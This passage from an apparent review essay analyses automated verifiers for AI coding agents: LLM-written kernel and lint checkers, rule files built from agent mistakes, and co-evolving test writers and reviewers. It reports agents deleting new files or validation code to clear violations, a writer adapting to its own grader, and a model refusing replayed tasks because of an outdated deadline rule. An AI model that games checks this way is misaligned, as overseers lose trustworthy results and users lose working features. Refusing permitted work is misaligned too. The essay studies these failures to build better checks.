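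From 61 fixes, KNighter produced 39 valid checkers, of which 37 also gave few enough warnings or false alarms to be useful. The average cost was $0.24 per fix. With checkers from another 100 fixes for null-pointer mistakes included, KNighter found 92 previously unknown bugs, and developers had confirmed 77 of them when the paper appeared. The bugs had been in the kernel for 4.3 years on average, so the checkers caught mistakes that existing checks and reviewers had missed.

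People still supplied the knowledge of what was wrong. Each past fix provides two reference cases, since the code before the fix should trigger a warning and the code after it should not. KNighter extends a human correction to the rest of the kernel, but it can't verify that the original correction was right.

False alarms were common even after an LLM had filtered the warnings. Of the 90 warnings left from the first 61 fixes, 29 (32%) were false. In 18 of the 29, the checker had the right pattern but mishandled a condition, for example by missing an earlier check on the pointer. Developers looking for old bugs can accept this rate. It would be much worse in a check that blocks changes, because an agent would have to rewrite correct code to get past it.

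Two later benchmarks tested rule-writing on more models. *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues, 2026) introduced LintBench, a set of 113 real checks from Android's official linter. The model sees only a description of each rule and must write the check. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 300 tasks based on fixes for security flaws, with 50 minutes for each.

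| Study | Starting point | Success rate | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | a past fix | 61% | valid, with few warnings or few false alarms in a sample |
| Fakorede and colleagues | a description | 57–85%, depending on the model | passes the tests for the original check |
| He and colleagues | a past fix | 32% on average, 45% at best | separates flawed from fixed code, has few false alarms and satisfies an LLM judge |

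The LintBench scores in the table are for models that received error messages and relevant documentation and could revise their check up to four times. With prompting alone, each model solved between 30% and 65% of the tasks in five independent attempts, depending on the prompt. Most early failures came from models inventing parts of the linter's programming interface, which compiler errors helped them correct. Of the checks that compiled but never passed, 87% missed violations they should have caught. The best model had 16 such failures, and doubling its limit from five calls to ten fixed none of them.

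LintBench probably overstates how many of these rules are ready to use. The models revised their rules using error messages from the same tests that decide the final score, although they didn't see the tests' code. The scoring also ignores extra warnings unless a test includes clean code that should produce none, so a rule could pass LintBench and still raise many false alarms in a real project.

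CheckerBench looks for false alarms in a wider scan of the code. About 74% of the agents' checkers distinguished the flawed version from the fixed one, but only 32% met every requirement. Excess false alarms caused 16% of the failures that He and colleagues analysed. A rule that correctly flags the original mistake and accepts its fix may therefore still work badly on the rest of the project.

The 32% also reflects how the agents worked, because the judge scores their process as well as the result. For one model, dropping the requirements for a good process and a normal finish raised the pass rate from 40% to 49%. He and colleagues saw a larger effect when they hid the checker's output from the same model while it was writing the checker. Its pass rate fell from 40% to 13%, although other differences between the runs may explain part of the drop.

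### Repairing the violation or deleting the code

A lint rule can flag a violation, but the agent decides how to get rid of the warning. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested this on 25 proposed changes to open-source projects. Each change added a small feature, and together they contained 31 planted defects, mostly violations of project rules. Three Claude models each worked on every change five times without a checker and five times with findings from a commercial one, which gave each violation's location and the goal of the repair.

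A run counted as repaired only if every defect was gone, the code compiled and the feature was still there. The checker also warned the agent if it deleted a file the change had added. Wynter repeated the experiment with this check turned off.

| Model | Repaired, alone | Repaired, with checker | Feature removed, alone | Feature removed, with checker but no deletion check | Feature removed, with full checker |
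|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 of 125 | 19 of 125 | 7 of 125 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 of 125 | 29 of 125 | 2 of 125 |
| Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 of 125 | 17 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

The largest model, Fable, removed the feature in 35% of its runs when it worked alone. Deleting a new file is the quickest way to remove a violation inside it, and a metric that checks only whether the violation is gone would count the deletion as a success. This is gaming even if the model doesn't mean to cheat. The other findings did little to prevent feature removal in the two smaller models, but the deletion check nearly eliminated it in Sonnet and Fable.

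The deletion check looked only for deleted or emptied files, so it missed 21 repairs of Python code in which the agent kept the file but deleted the part that validated incoming data. These repairs satisfied the rule about dependencies but removed the feature's purpose. A loop that adds lint rules may therefore need further checks that agents satisfy those rules without removing what the code is meant to do.

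An incomplete rule can also make an agent less careful. One planted defect broke four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one of those calls. Haiku fixed only the reported call in four out of five runs with the checker, but it repaired the whole defect in every run without the checker.

Wynter's company makes the checker, and the agents that used it received different instructions from those that didn't. The checker detected all 31 planted defects, while nine free tools together detected eight. The study therefore shows how agents respond to accurate findings, which a checker might not supply on an unfamiliar project. The deletion results are still convincing because they come from turning off one part of the checker and leaving the rest unchanged.

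### Do accumulated rules improve an agent?

Aggarwal and Ghalaty wanted every accepted review comment that revealed a general mistake to become a permanent rule. Over about four weeks, their instruction file grew from 5 behavioural rules to 18, along with coding standards and a checklist that the agent goes through before submitting code. They tracked nine kinds of mistake after adding a rule against each, and found no recurrences in 74 "session-exposures".

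That number makes the evidence look stronger than it is. There were only 11 working sessions, and each session after a rule's introduction counts as one exposure to that rule, even if the agent had no chance to repeat the mistake. A rule from the first session therefore has ten exposures, and one from the third has eight. Only four sessions were mainly for writing code, while others were for reviewing code or investigating failures. A session in which the agent wrote no log messages would still count as an exposure to the rule against pasting values into them.

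The study also had no control group and didn't measure how often the mistakes happened before the rules, so the agent might have avoided some of them without the rules. Aggarwal and Ghalaty call the result observational. The rules were written in prose, and 7 of the 18 behavioural rules came from human reviewers, more than from any other source. The deployment shows that a team can collect its reviewers' corrections in a form that agents use, but not how much the corrections improved the agents.

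Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tried to measure what happens when a rule is missing. Over six weeks, the study recorded 118 failures in a personal collection of notes, job applications and scripts that three AI tools edited daily. Written rules fixed 23 of them, executable code fixed 38, and direct corrections without any new rule fixed the other 57.

For five past failures, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi restored the files to their state just before the fix and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the original task again, three times with the fix and three times without it. The agent refused one of the five tasks in every run. The table shows how often the other four failures happened again.

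| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old totals in the documentation after adding an item | lint check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden punctuation mark in a letter | lint check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Discarding unsaved work with a Git command | command guard | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

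The lint check for outdated totals worked in both runs that used it. Each time, it blocked the agent's first attempt and printed the wrong lines and the correct number, and the agent then fixed the lines. There are two runs rather than three because the agent declined the task once.

The zeros in the other results are weaker evidence than they appear that some fixes are no longer needed. Only the reversed-decision task tested whether a written rule was still necessary. In the punctuation task, a written ban remained in both conditions, so the agent may have been following the ban. In the Git task, the agent never tried the dangerous command, so the guard had nothing to block. The original failures also happened with other models, and the reconstructed tasks may have left out whatever triggered them.

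In tests on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, one written rule seemed to have no effect. The rule was meant to stop the agent from greatly overestimating how long a job would take, but the agent still did so in two of three runs, the same as without the rule.

Stale documentation was the largest category of failure, with 48 of the 118 cases, although 35 of those 48 came from a thorough search on a single day. Each new check blocked one form of it, and another form appeared within one to nine days. After a check for files that have to change together, outdated totals appeared. A check for totals followed on 3 October, and by 9 October the documentation referred to scripts by their old names.

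These failures keep appearing because the files keep changing, so a better model may not prevent them. The lint checks worked as intended, but each covered only the pattern its author had already seen.

### Obsolete rules and the cost of keeping them

Aggarwal and Ghalaty describe their system as a ratchet, in which the set of mistakes the agent can detect only grows. This is partly true of executable checks that every change must pass, because adding a check can't let through anything the existing checks reject. Written rules don't guarantee this, since a model may follow a new instruction and neglect an old one.

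One rule in their own deployment had to be weakened. It required the agent to close every resource of a certain type after use. A later rule prohibited closing network clients that the software framework manages, which are resources of that type. An agent using one of these clients couldn't obey both rules. The team found the conflict during a code review and narrowed the first rule. If both rules had been executable checks, no change that used such a client could have passed until somebody noticed the conflict.

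False alarms also accumulate. Suppose every lint rule wrongly flags 1% of good changes, and the errors are independent. With 18 rules, about 17% of good changes would trigger at least one false alarm, and with 100 rules, about 63% would. Real rules differ widely in how often they are wrong, and many apply to only a few files. But a loop that adds a rule after every mistake will eventually reject a lot of good work unless its rules are very precise.

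A rule can also become harmful when circumstances change. One of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's written rules required agents to put off non-essential work when a deadline was near. In the replayed tasks, the files came from the past but the computer's clock showed the current date, so old deadlines looked urgent. Because of this rule, Sonnet 5.5 refused the task in 7 of the 30 runs, including all six runs of the task missing from the table.

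People rarely delete old rules. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a study of 1,867 projects in which instruction files more than tripled in length on average, and older instructions were less likely to be deleted than newer ones. In the six-week case study, the total rule text grew from about 4,900 to 15,100 words, even though its author cut it by a third during that time. Limiting the size of the main instruction file didn't stop the growth, because the rules moved into other files.

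Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests recording which model made each mistake, then repeating the original task without the rule whenever the model changes. If the mistake no longer happens, the rule can be removed. The 30 main replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, which is cheap enough to repeat regularly. However, three clean runs aren't enough to justify removing a rule, because a model that still makes the mistake 20% of the time will avoid it in all three about half the time.

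It makes sense to retire written rules first, because they take up space whenever the agent loads them and may never have worked. A precise lint check that never fires is almost no burden to keep, and one that guards against something as serious as deleting unsaved work may be worth keeping even after hundreds of clean runs.

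## Evolving the evaluator together with the agent

New tests and lint rules extend a verifier one piece at a time. In co-evolution, the loop changes both the verifier and the system it judges, each in response to the other. Ideally, the verifier starts to catch new kinds of mistakes as the system stops making the old ones. But the two could also get worse together, with a bad verifier approving bad work, so designers usually keep some trusted part of the process fixed.

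### When do more generated tests help?

A simple way to use generated tests is to have a model write several programs and several tests for a problem, run every program on every test, and choose the program that passes the most. Some of the tests will be wrong, so a wrong program may win. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this method can be trusted. The answer depends on a quantity they call μ:

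μ = p_u × (1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u) × p_00

p_u is the share of generated tests that are correct. p_01 is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and p_00 is the chance that it passes a wrong test. Wang and colleagues assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. The first term is then the share of tests that only the correct program passes, and the second is the share that only the wrong program passes. So μ is the correct program's average lead per test.

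Suppose p_01 is 0.5 and p_00 is 0.4. If 60% of the tests are correct, μ is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. The correct program passes 60% of the tests on average, and the wrong one passes 46%. If only 30% of the tests are correct, μ is 0.15 − 0.28 = −0.13, and the correct program passes 30% on average while the wrong one passes 43%. The table shows roughly how often the correct program passes more tests than the wrong one, assuming test results are independent.

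| Number of tests | 60% of tests correct | 30% of tests correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 19% |
| 30 | 85% | 11% |
| 100 | 98% | 2% |

Adding tests makes the choice more reliable when μ is positive and less reliable when μ is negative. With these values of p_01 and p_00, μ changes sign when about 44% of the tests are correct.

The independence assumption leaves out repeated errors. Suppose the leap-year function ignores the century rule and the model writing the tests never tests a century year. The function then passes all of the model's correct tests, so p_01 is 1 and the first term of μ is zero. μ can't be positive for this program, however many tests the model writes.

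### Training one model to write code and tests

Wang and colleagues used μ to design a training method called CURE, in which a single model learns to write both programs and tests. For each problem, it writes 16 of each. The training data includes trusted tests, and a program counts as correct if it passes all of them. Each program gets a reward based on how many trusted tests it passes.

If every correct program passes a generated test, the test's reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails, the test loses one point for each wrong program that passes. The table gives an example with four correct and six wrong programs.

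| Generated test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Trivial | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Impossible to pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misleading | 3 | 3 | −3 |

The reward based on μ gives no credit for trivial or impossible tests, the two easy ways to game simpler rewards. Wang and colleagues compared it with a simpler reward that gave a test one point if all correct programs passed it. With the simpler reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests and 14.7% of the wrong ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% with the reward based on μ.

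Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, were trained on 4,500 problems. Averaged over both models and five benchmarks, the share of correct tests rose by 37.8 points. Coding accuracy rose by 5.3 points with a single attempt and by 9.0 points when the model's own tests were used to choose among 16 programs. The models improved much more at writing tests than at writing code, and the better tests made it easier to pick out good programs.

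Unlike earlier methods of training test writers, CURE doesn't need a correct program for each problem. But it still needs the trusted tests, which also supply the coder's entire reward. Training doesn't use the model's own tests to score its programs, so the coder learns from a fixed verifier while the model also learns to write better tests.

Another of their experiments comes closer to replacing the verifier. They took a 4-billion-parameter CURE model and used the tests it wrote as the only reward for training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. After 150 steps, the improvement was comparable to that from trusted tests. This is encouraging because a project without trusted tests could use a test writer trained elsewhere. However, the test writer stayed fixed during this training and had itself learned from trusted tests.

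### Separating the coder from the test writer

In Code-A1, which uses two opposing models, the tests written during training do affect the coder's reward. Wang and colleagues (a different team from CURE's) compared it with ordinary training on human-written tests and with a single model that wrote both the code and the tests, without seeing the program while it wrote tests. The table gives average scores on three coding benchmarks.

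| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Human-written tests | One model for both jobs | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.2% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| 3 billion | 60.8% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.2% |
| 7 billion | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

Code-A1 scores highest at every size, but its lead over human-written tests is never more than about one point. Changing the tests during training seems to add even less. The smallest coder reached 56.8% with the fixed suite from the finished test writer, described earlier, and only 0.2 points more when it trained against an evolving test writer. So most of the benefit in this experiment came from having good tests, whether or not they changed as the coder improved.

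One of their examples does show an evolving test writer finding a blind spot in human-written tests. The problem was to find all sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target, without listing any set twice. The coder's program passed the human-written tests, but it could repeat a set when the list contained duplicates. Before training, the test writer mostly produced ordinary lists. Later it produced lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, for which the program repeats a set. The test writer also had to predict the right answer for each list, but a known correct program corrected its wrong predictions during training.

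Wang and colleagues also compared Code-A1 with CURE. Their trained 3-billion-parameter model scored 66.2%, ahead of the 64.3% for CURE's 7-billion-parameter model. They note that the starting models differed. This difference makes the comparison almost meaningless, because Code-A1's 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.4% before any training, slightly more than CURE's 14-billion-parameter model did after training.

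### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluator

The Red Queen Gödel Machine applies co-evolution to agents that edit their own code. Its name refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and the researchers have since revised it and added experiments.

The system builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine and also rates a possible parent by the success of its descendants. Each member of its archive is a workspace with several agents in it. For a coding task, these are a coder, a code reviewer that accepts or rejects the coder's changes, and an agent that can edit everything in the workspace, including its own code. As Iacob and colleagues explain, the search then proceeds in periods called epochs:

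1. The system freezes one reviewer, which judges the work of every coder until the epoch ends.
2. The search continues as usual. New workspaces contain edited reviewers as well as edited coders, and the edited reviewers become challengers.
3. The system scores the current reviewer and its challengers on an anchor. For one of the coding benchmarks, the anchor consists of real code changes that people accepted or rejected.
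4. At the end of the epoch, the reviewer with the best anchor score takes over. In a tie, the current reviewer stays.
5. If the reviewer has changed, the system erases every score that the old one gave and recalculates the ranking of the archive. Scores from trusted tests remain.

To be cautious, the system sets the anchor score at the 5th percentile of its estimate of a reviewer's accuracy, which penalises reviewers tested on few cases. A reviewer that is right on 8 of 10 cases scores about 0.53, while one that is right on 75 of 100 scores about 0.67, despite its lower raw accuracy.

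Erasing old scores prevents the ranking from mixing two standards. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 90% of a mediocre coder's changes, and a strict new reviewer accepted 60% of a better coder's changes. If both scores stayed in the archive, the search would favour the mediocre coder. In a control run that kept the old scores, the ranking hardly changed when a new reviewer replaced the old one.

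Rescoring old agents takes extra computation, which would grow with the square of the number of evaluations if the system replaced its reviewer after each evaluation. The system therefore doubles the gap between possible replacements each time, which keeps the total number of rescored results below twice the number of evaluations in the search.

A test of the individual parts illustrates the plateau that the design is meant to prevent. With a fixed reviewer, a paper-writing agent ended up with all 75 of its validation papers accepted, so the reviewer could no longer distinguish better papers from worse ones. When the system could replace the reviewer, about 90% of the agent's papers were accepted by the end, which left some room for comparison. The replaceable reviewer was also more accurate on the anchor than the fixed one (95.0% compared with 78.2%), although the first figure has a margin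 of about ten points.

### Did the evolving reviewer produce better coders?

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* compares the system with HGM-H, a baseline with the same kind of search but a fixed evaluator. The main coding result comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the underlying model. The other coding result comes from Polyglot.

| Benchmark | HGM-H | Red Queen Gödel Machine | Difference |
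|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 75.0% (21 of 28 tasks) | 82.1% (23 of 28 tasks) | 2 tasks |
| Polyglot | 69.9% (116 of 166 tasks) | 71.7% (119 of 166 tasks) | 3 tasks |

Chance could easily produce either difference. The standard error is more than seven points for a score near 80% on 28 tasks, and about 3.6 points for a score near 70% on 166 tasks. Each figure also comes from a single search, and a second search could have ended with a different coder. The Polyglot search used 26–42% fewer tokens to find its coder, which may be the more useful result, but that saving also comes from a single pair of runs.

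The DeepSWE coder was also ahead of HGM-H's coder by two tasks at medium reasoning effort and by one at high effort. These comparisons use the same two coders and the same 28 tasks, so they add little independent evidence.

The paper's appendix also gives reason to doubt that better reviewing produced the DeepSWE gain. It gives no figures for the original reviewer, but every other reviewer before the last one accepted at least 81% of the changes that failed the tests and at least 88% of those that passed. The researchers acknowledge that these reviewers gave the search "almost no signal". The search found its winning coder while one of these reviewers was in place.

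The last reviewer was better at telling working changes from failing ones. On 337 changes that it and an earlier reviewer both judged, it accepted 47% of the working changes and 19% of the failing ones, while the earlier reviewers accepted 89% and 85%. By the earlier odds formula, its approval multiplied the odds that a change worked by about 2.5, compared with only 1.05 for the earlier reviewers.

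But this reviewer took over too late to help. The search found its best coder after spending about a fifth of its tokens, and it ranked none higher after that, even once the reviewer had improved. HGM-H found its best coder about a sixth of the way through. So the Red Queen Gödel Machine kept improving for somewhat longer than the baseline, but both spent most of their runs without further improvement.

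If better reviewing wasn't responsible, working on a reviewer may have helped by leading the editing agent to ideas that were useful for coding. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of the accepted edits to the code changed both the coder and the reviewer, or something they shared. For example, an early edit on the path to the winning coder gave the reviewer a way to look up files and gave the coder a checklist for meeting the task's requirements. A fair test would include a reviewer that the system can edit but whose verdicts don't affect the search.

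The researchers repeated only one of their main comparisons, the one involving robots, and in it they changed the tasks over time rather than a learned evaluator. Agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk. In one group of searches the walking task stayed the same, and in the other the researchers added larger and larger obstacles on a schedule. They then asked the resulting agents to write reward functions for jumping.

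All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five without them. The average jumping score was 19% higher (0.365 with obstacles and 0.306 without). With only five searches in each group, the result is suggestive at best. It also doesn't show that a system can find a better evaluator by itself, because people decided in advance how the tasks would change.

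### Papers and proofs

The largest gain was in paper writing, which has no test suite to score the work. The writing agent drafts a full paper from the title and abstract of a real machine learning paper. To compare the finished writing agents, the researchers had each one produce 100 papers and gave them all to four automatic reviewers. Two reviewers came from earlier projects, one from the HGM-H search, and one from the Red Queen Gödel Machine.

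| Reviewer | Papers accepted from the HGM-H writer | From the Red Queen writer at similar search cost | From the best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| DGM-H | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| HGM-H | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| Red Queen | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

This gap is too large to be explained by which papers the reviewers happened to see. It also remains without the system's own reviewer, with averages of 25.7% for the HGM-H writer and 43.7% for the best Red Queen writer. The best Red Queen writer required five times as much search as the baseline, but the one found with a similar amount of search did almost as well. It is uncertain whether another pair of searches would give the same result.

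It is also unclear whether the papers got better. No human expert read them, and different automatic reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the same writer's papers. The agents started as single calls to a language model, with no way to run experiments. A higher acceptance rate may therefore mostly mean that the papers were more convincing to language models.

The results for mathematical proofs are mixed. Three automatic graders marked each agent's proofs for 20 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, giving 7 points for a complete proof. The comparison included IMO25, a system people designed specifically for such problems.

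| Proof writer | Average score | Average without the Red Queen grader | Share with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO25 | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55.0% |
| HGM-H | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45.0% |
| Best Red Queen writer | 4.33 | 4.03 | 48.3% |

The best Red Queen writer has the highest average score only if the average includes the grader that evolved with it. That grader gave it full marks on 60% of the problems, while the other two did so on 40% and 45%, as one would expect if the writer had partly adapted to its own grader. A second Red Queen writer, which the researchers chose for doing well at both writing and grading, scored 3.73, the same as the baseline.

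The paper reports a standard error of about 0.4 points for these averages, but this calculation treats three grades of the same proof as three independent results. If the graders mostly agree, the true standard error is closer to 0.7 points, which is larger than any of the differences in the table.

The researchers also tested which parts of the method mattered for proofs, using a different model. Brackets give 95% intervals.

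| Version | Proof writer's score | Grader's agreement with human grades |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.60 [2.55, 4.67] | 67.3% [57.6, 76.9] |
| Without the adversarial objective | 3.14 [2.13, 4.20] | 58.8% [47.6, 69.8] |
| Without evaluator replacement | 2.64 [1.74, 3.55] | 56.0% [44.7, 67.2] |
| Both roles editable, fixed evaluator | 3.05 [2.11, 4.04] | 65.7% [55.9, 75.1] |

The full method ranks first in both columns, but all the intervals overlap. The last two versions both kept the search's evaluator fixed, yet their graders' scores differed by almost ten points, so replacing the evaluator can't explain every difference of this size. The last version is also similar to the control that the DeepSWE experiment lacked. Its grader scored within two points of the full method's, which fits the idea that editing two roles together is useful even when the evaluator doesn't change.

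### Choosing a verifier by its worst result

*Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to tasks without right answers, such as writing a story or giving advice. Its method, UCoE, doesn't train any model. The verifier is a small program that has a language model score a response on several criteria and then combines the scores.

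For each task, an agent writes a draft, the verifier identifies the criterion on which the draft is weakest, and the agent makes one repair. The agent returns the repaired version only if the verifier scores it higher than the draft by a set margin. An accepted repair may add a general lesson to the agent's memory. From time to time, a language model proposes new verifiers based on the completed tasks.

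To compare verifiers, UCoE uses pairs of responses that differ in one respect. It takes an ordinary response and damages it, for instance by deleting required content, adding an unsupported claim or inserting irrelevant material. The original should then score higher than the damaged copy. This is much like mutation testing, except that the method plants faults in text to test a grader. Each kind of damage forms a family of pairs, and a verifier's score depends only on its worst family:

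driving capacity = ¼ × the lowest value of (2 × accuracy − 1) in any family

| Verifier | Missing content | Unsupported claims | Irrelevant material | Average accuracy | Driving capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 55% | 82% | 0.025 |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.125 |

Verifier A has the higher average accuracy, but UCoE's rule would select B because A can barely recognise irrelevant material. The rule is sensible for a loop that may learn to exploit a verifier's weakest point. B should detect at least 75% of the agent's faults, whatever the mix of these three kinds, if natural faults are no harder to detect than planted ones. The rule doesn't protect against kinds of fault for which nobody has made a family of planted examples.

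A new verifier replaces the current one only if it does better on the worst family, wins more pairs than it loses on a separate set, and isn't much worse on any family.

Xu and colleagues compared UCoE's responses with the same model's responses without feedback. A larger model judged each pair in both orders, so 50% would mean no difference. On average over six benchmarks, it preferred UCoE's response 59.0% of the time when an 8-billion-parameter model generated both responses, and 57.2% when a 27-billion-parameter model did. Four other feedback methods, which also allowed one repair, mostly scored below 50%, so using a poor verifier was often worse than leaving the draft alone.

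A language model's preference isn't proof of quality, so results on tasks with checkable answers are useful. On these tasks, the smaller model's average rose from 36.06% to 38.48%. Its score rose by 4.7 points on following precise instructions and by 2.6 points on mathematics, and didn't change on code. The other feedback methods all lowered the code score.

Evolving the verifier contributed little to these gains. Xu and colleagues tested UCoE on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, removing one part of the system at a time.

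| Version | Preference over no feedback |
|---|---|
| Full UCoE | 58.3% |
| Random initial verifier | 56.7% |
| Verifier that never changes | 56.6% |
| No additions to memory | 56.7% |
| No repair of the current response | 50.8% |

Almost the entire advantage disappears without repairs to the current response, but 6.6 of the 8.3 points remain with a verifier that never changes. The other 1.7 points could be a real benefit of evolving the verifier, but the difference is small and comes from one benchmark and one model. The agent also went through the tasks only once, with one repair for each, so it had little opportunity to reach the limits of a fixed verifier. An evolving verifier might matter more in a longer loop.

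### The part that stays fixed

All four systems change how they judge work, but each relies on something that the loop can't change.

| System | What the loop changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | the model that writes programs and tests | trusted tests for every training problem |
| Code-A1 | the coder and the test writer | a correct program for every training problem |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | the agents' code and the current evaluator | the anchor, the scoring code and the model's weights |
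| UCoE | the verifier's criteria, how it combines them, and the agent's memory | the damaged pairs, the model that scores each criterion, and all model weights |

The fixed ground truth prevents drift, but it also limits how good the evaluator can become. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge in their July post that holding every replacement evaluator to it "pins the evaluation to whatever that ground truth can already measure". If the ground truth has no case that reveals a certain mistake, an evaluator gets no credit for catching it. A wrong answer in the ground truth is worse, because it favours evaluators that share the error.

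The paper proves a simple version of this limit. Suppose the system can measure each evaluator's exact accuracy on an anchor of 100 equally weighted cases. A challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it gets at least one more case right, so there can be at most 100 replacements before the evaluator is fixed again. In practice, replacements may stop much sooner, since challengers may not improve by one case at a time.

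UCoE may already have reached this point on one benchmark. In two verifier updates for story writing, driving capacity rose from slightly below zero to 0.25, the highest possible value. The new verifiers judged every pair correctly in every family used to choose them. They also did better on separate pairs of natural responses, so the updates seem to have been worthwhile. But UCoE requires the next verifier to do better on the worst family, and no verifier can improve on a perfect score. Someone would have to add harder pairs before the verifier could change again.

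An anchor that limits the evaluator may not limit the agent as much. Like the rules of Go, a modest set of trusted cases could be enough to select an evaluator that works well far beyond those cases. But selection doesn't guarantee this, because two evaluators with the same anchor score can behave very differently on new work.

### Can an adversarial objective go beyond the anchor?

In reply, Iacob and colleagues suggest adding other objectives to the target and using the anchor mainly to prevent drift. Their first example is an adversarial objective designed to correct a bias towards machine-written papers. The HGM-H reviewer accepted 45% of the human-written papers in its test set, but between 64% and 86% of the papers from the three writing agents.

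When a new reviewer takes over, the system collects the machine-written papers that the old one accepted. From then on, it chooses reviewers by this score:

score = ½ × accuracy on good papers + ¼ × accuracy on bad papers + ¼ × share of the collected papers rejected

The first two terms come from the anchor, and the last one is new. The reviewer that won under this rule accepted 32% of the human-written papers and 29% and 31% of those from the two Red Queen writers. Its accuracy on human-written papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the previous reviewer, a difference within the noise for 100 papers. So the objective changed the reviewer's behaviour in a way the anchor alone hadn't.

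But a stricter reviewer isn't necessarily more accurate. The new term counts every collected paper as a mistake by the old reviewer, even if the paper deserved to be accepted. Suppose 40% of the collected papers are good. A reviewer that judges every paper correctly rejects only the other 60%, so its score is 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.90. A reviewer that judges human-written papers correctly but rejects everything a machine wrote scores 1.00. The objective therefore gives a higher score to a reviewer that recognises machine-written text than to one that is always right.

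Similar acceptance rates aren't conclusive either, because a good reviewer should accept fewer of the machine-written papers if they are worse. The same reviewer accepted only 10% of the papers from the HGM-H writer, so it didn't treat all machine-written work like human work.

The DeepSWE experiment used the same kind of objective, and its benchmark's tests show which accepted changes worked. One of the last reviewer's predecessors accepted about 185 changes during the search, and roughly 88% of them passed the tests. If the system collected them all, as the paper's description implies, it rewarded the next reviewer mostly for rejecting working code. The last reviewer rejected 65% of the working changes it judged during the search.

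The proof experiment gives the reply some support, since the grader agreed with human grades 67.3% of the time with the adversarial objective and 58.8% without it. But the intervals overlap widely, and the anchor also contains human grades. Even if the difference is real, it would show that the objective helps a grader learn what the anchor measures, not that the grader can go further.

People would have to judge a sample of the machine-written papers to find out whether the stricter paper reviewer is also a better one. Their verdicts could also be used to correct the objective, by removing the papers they judged good from the collection before the next reviewer competes. But this would enlarge the anchor, because the verdicts would be new trusted cases from outside the loop.
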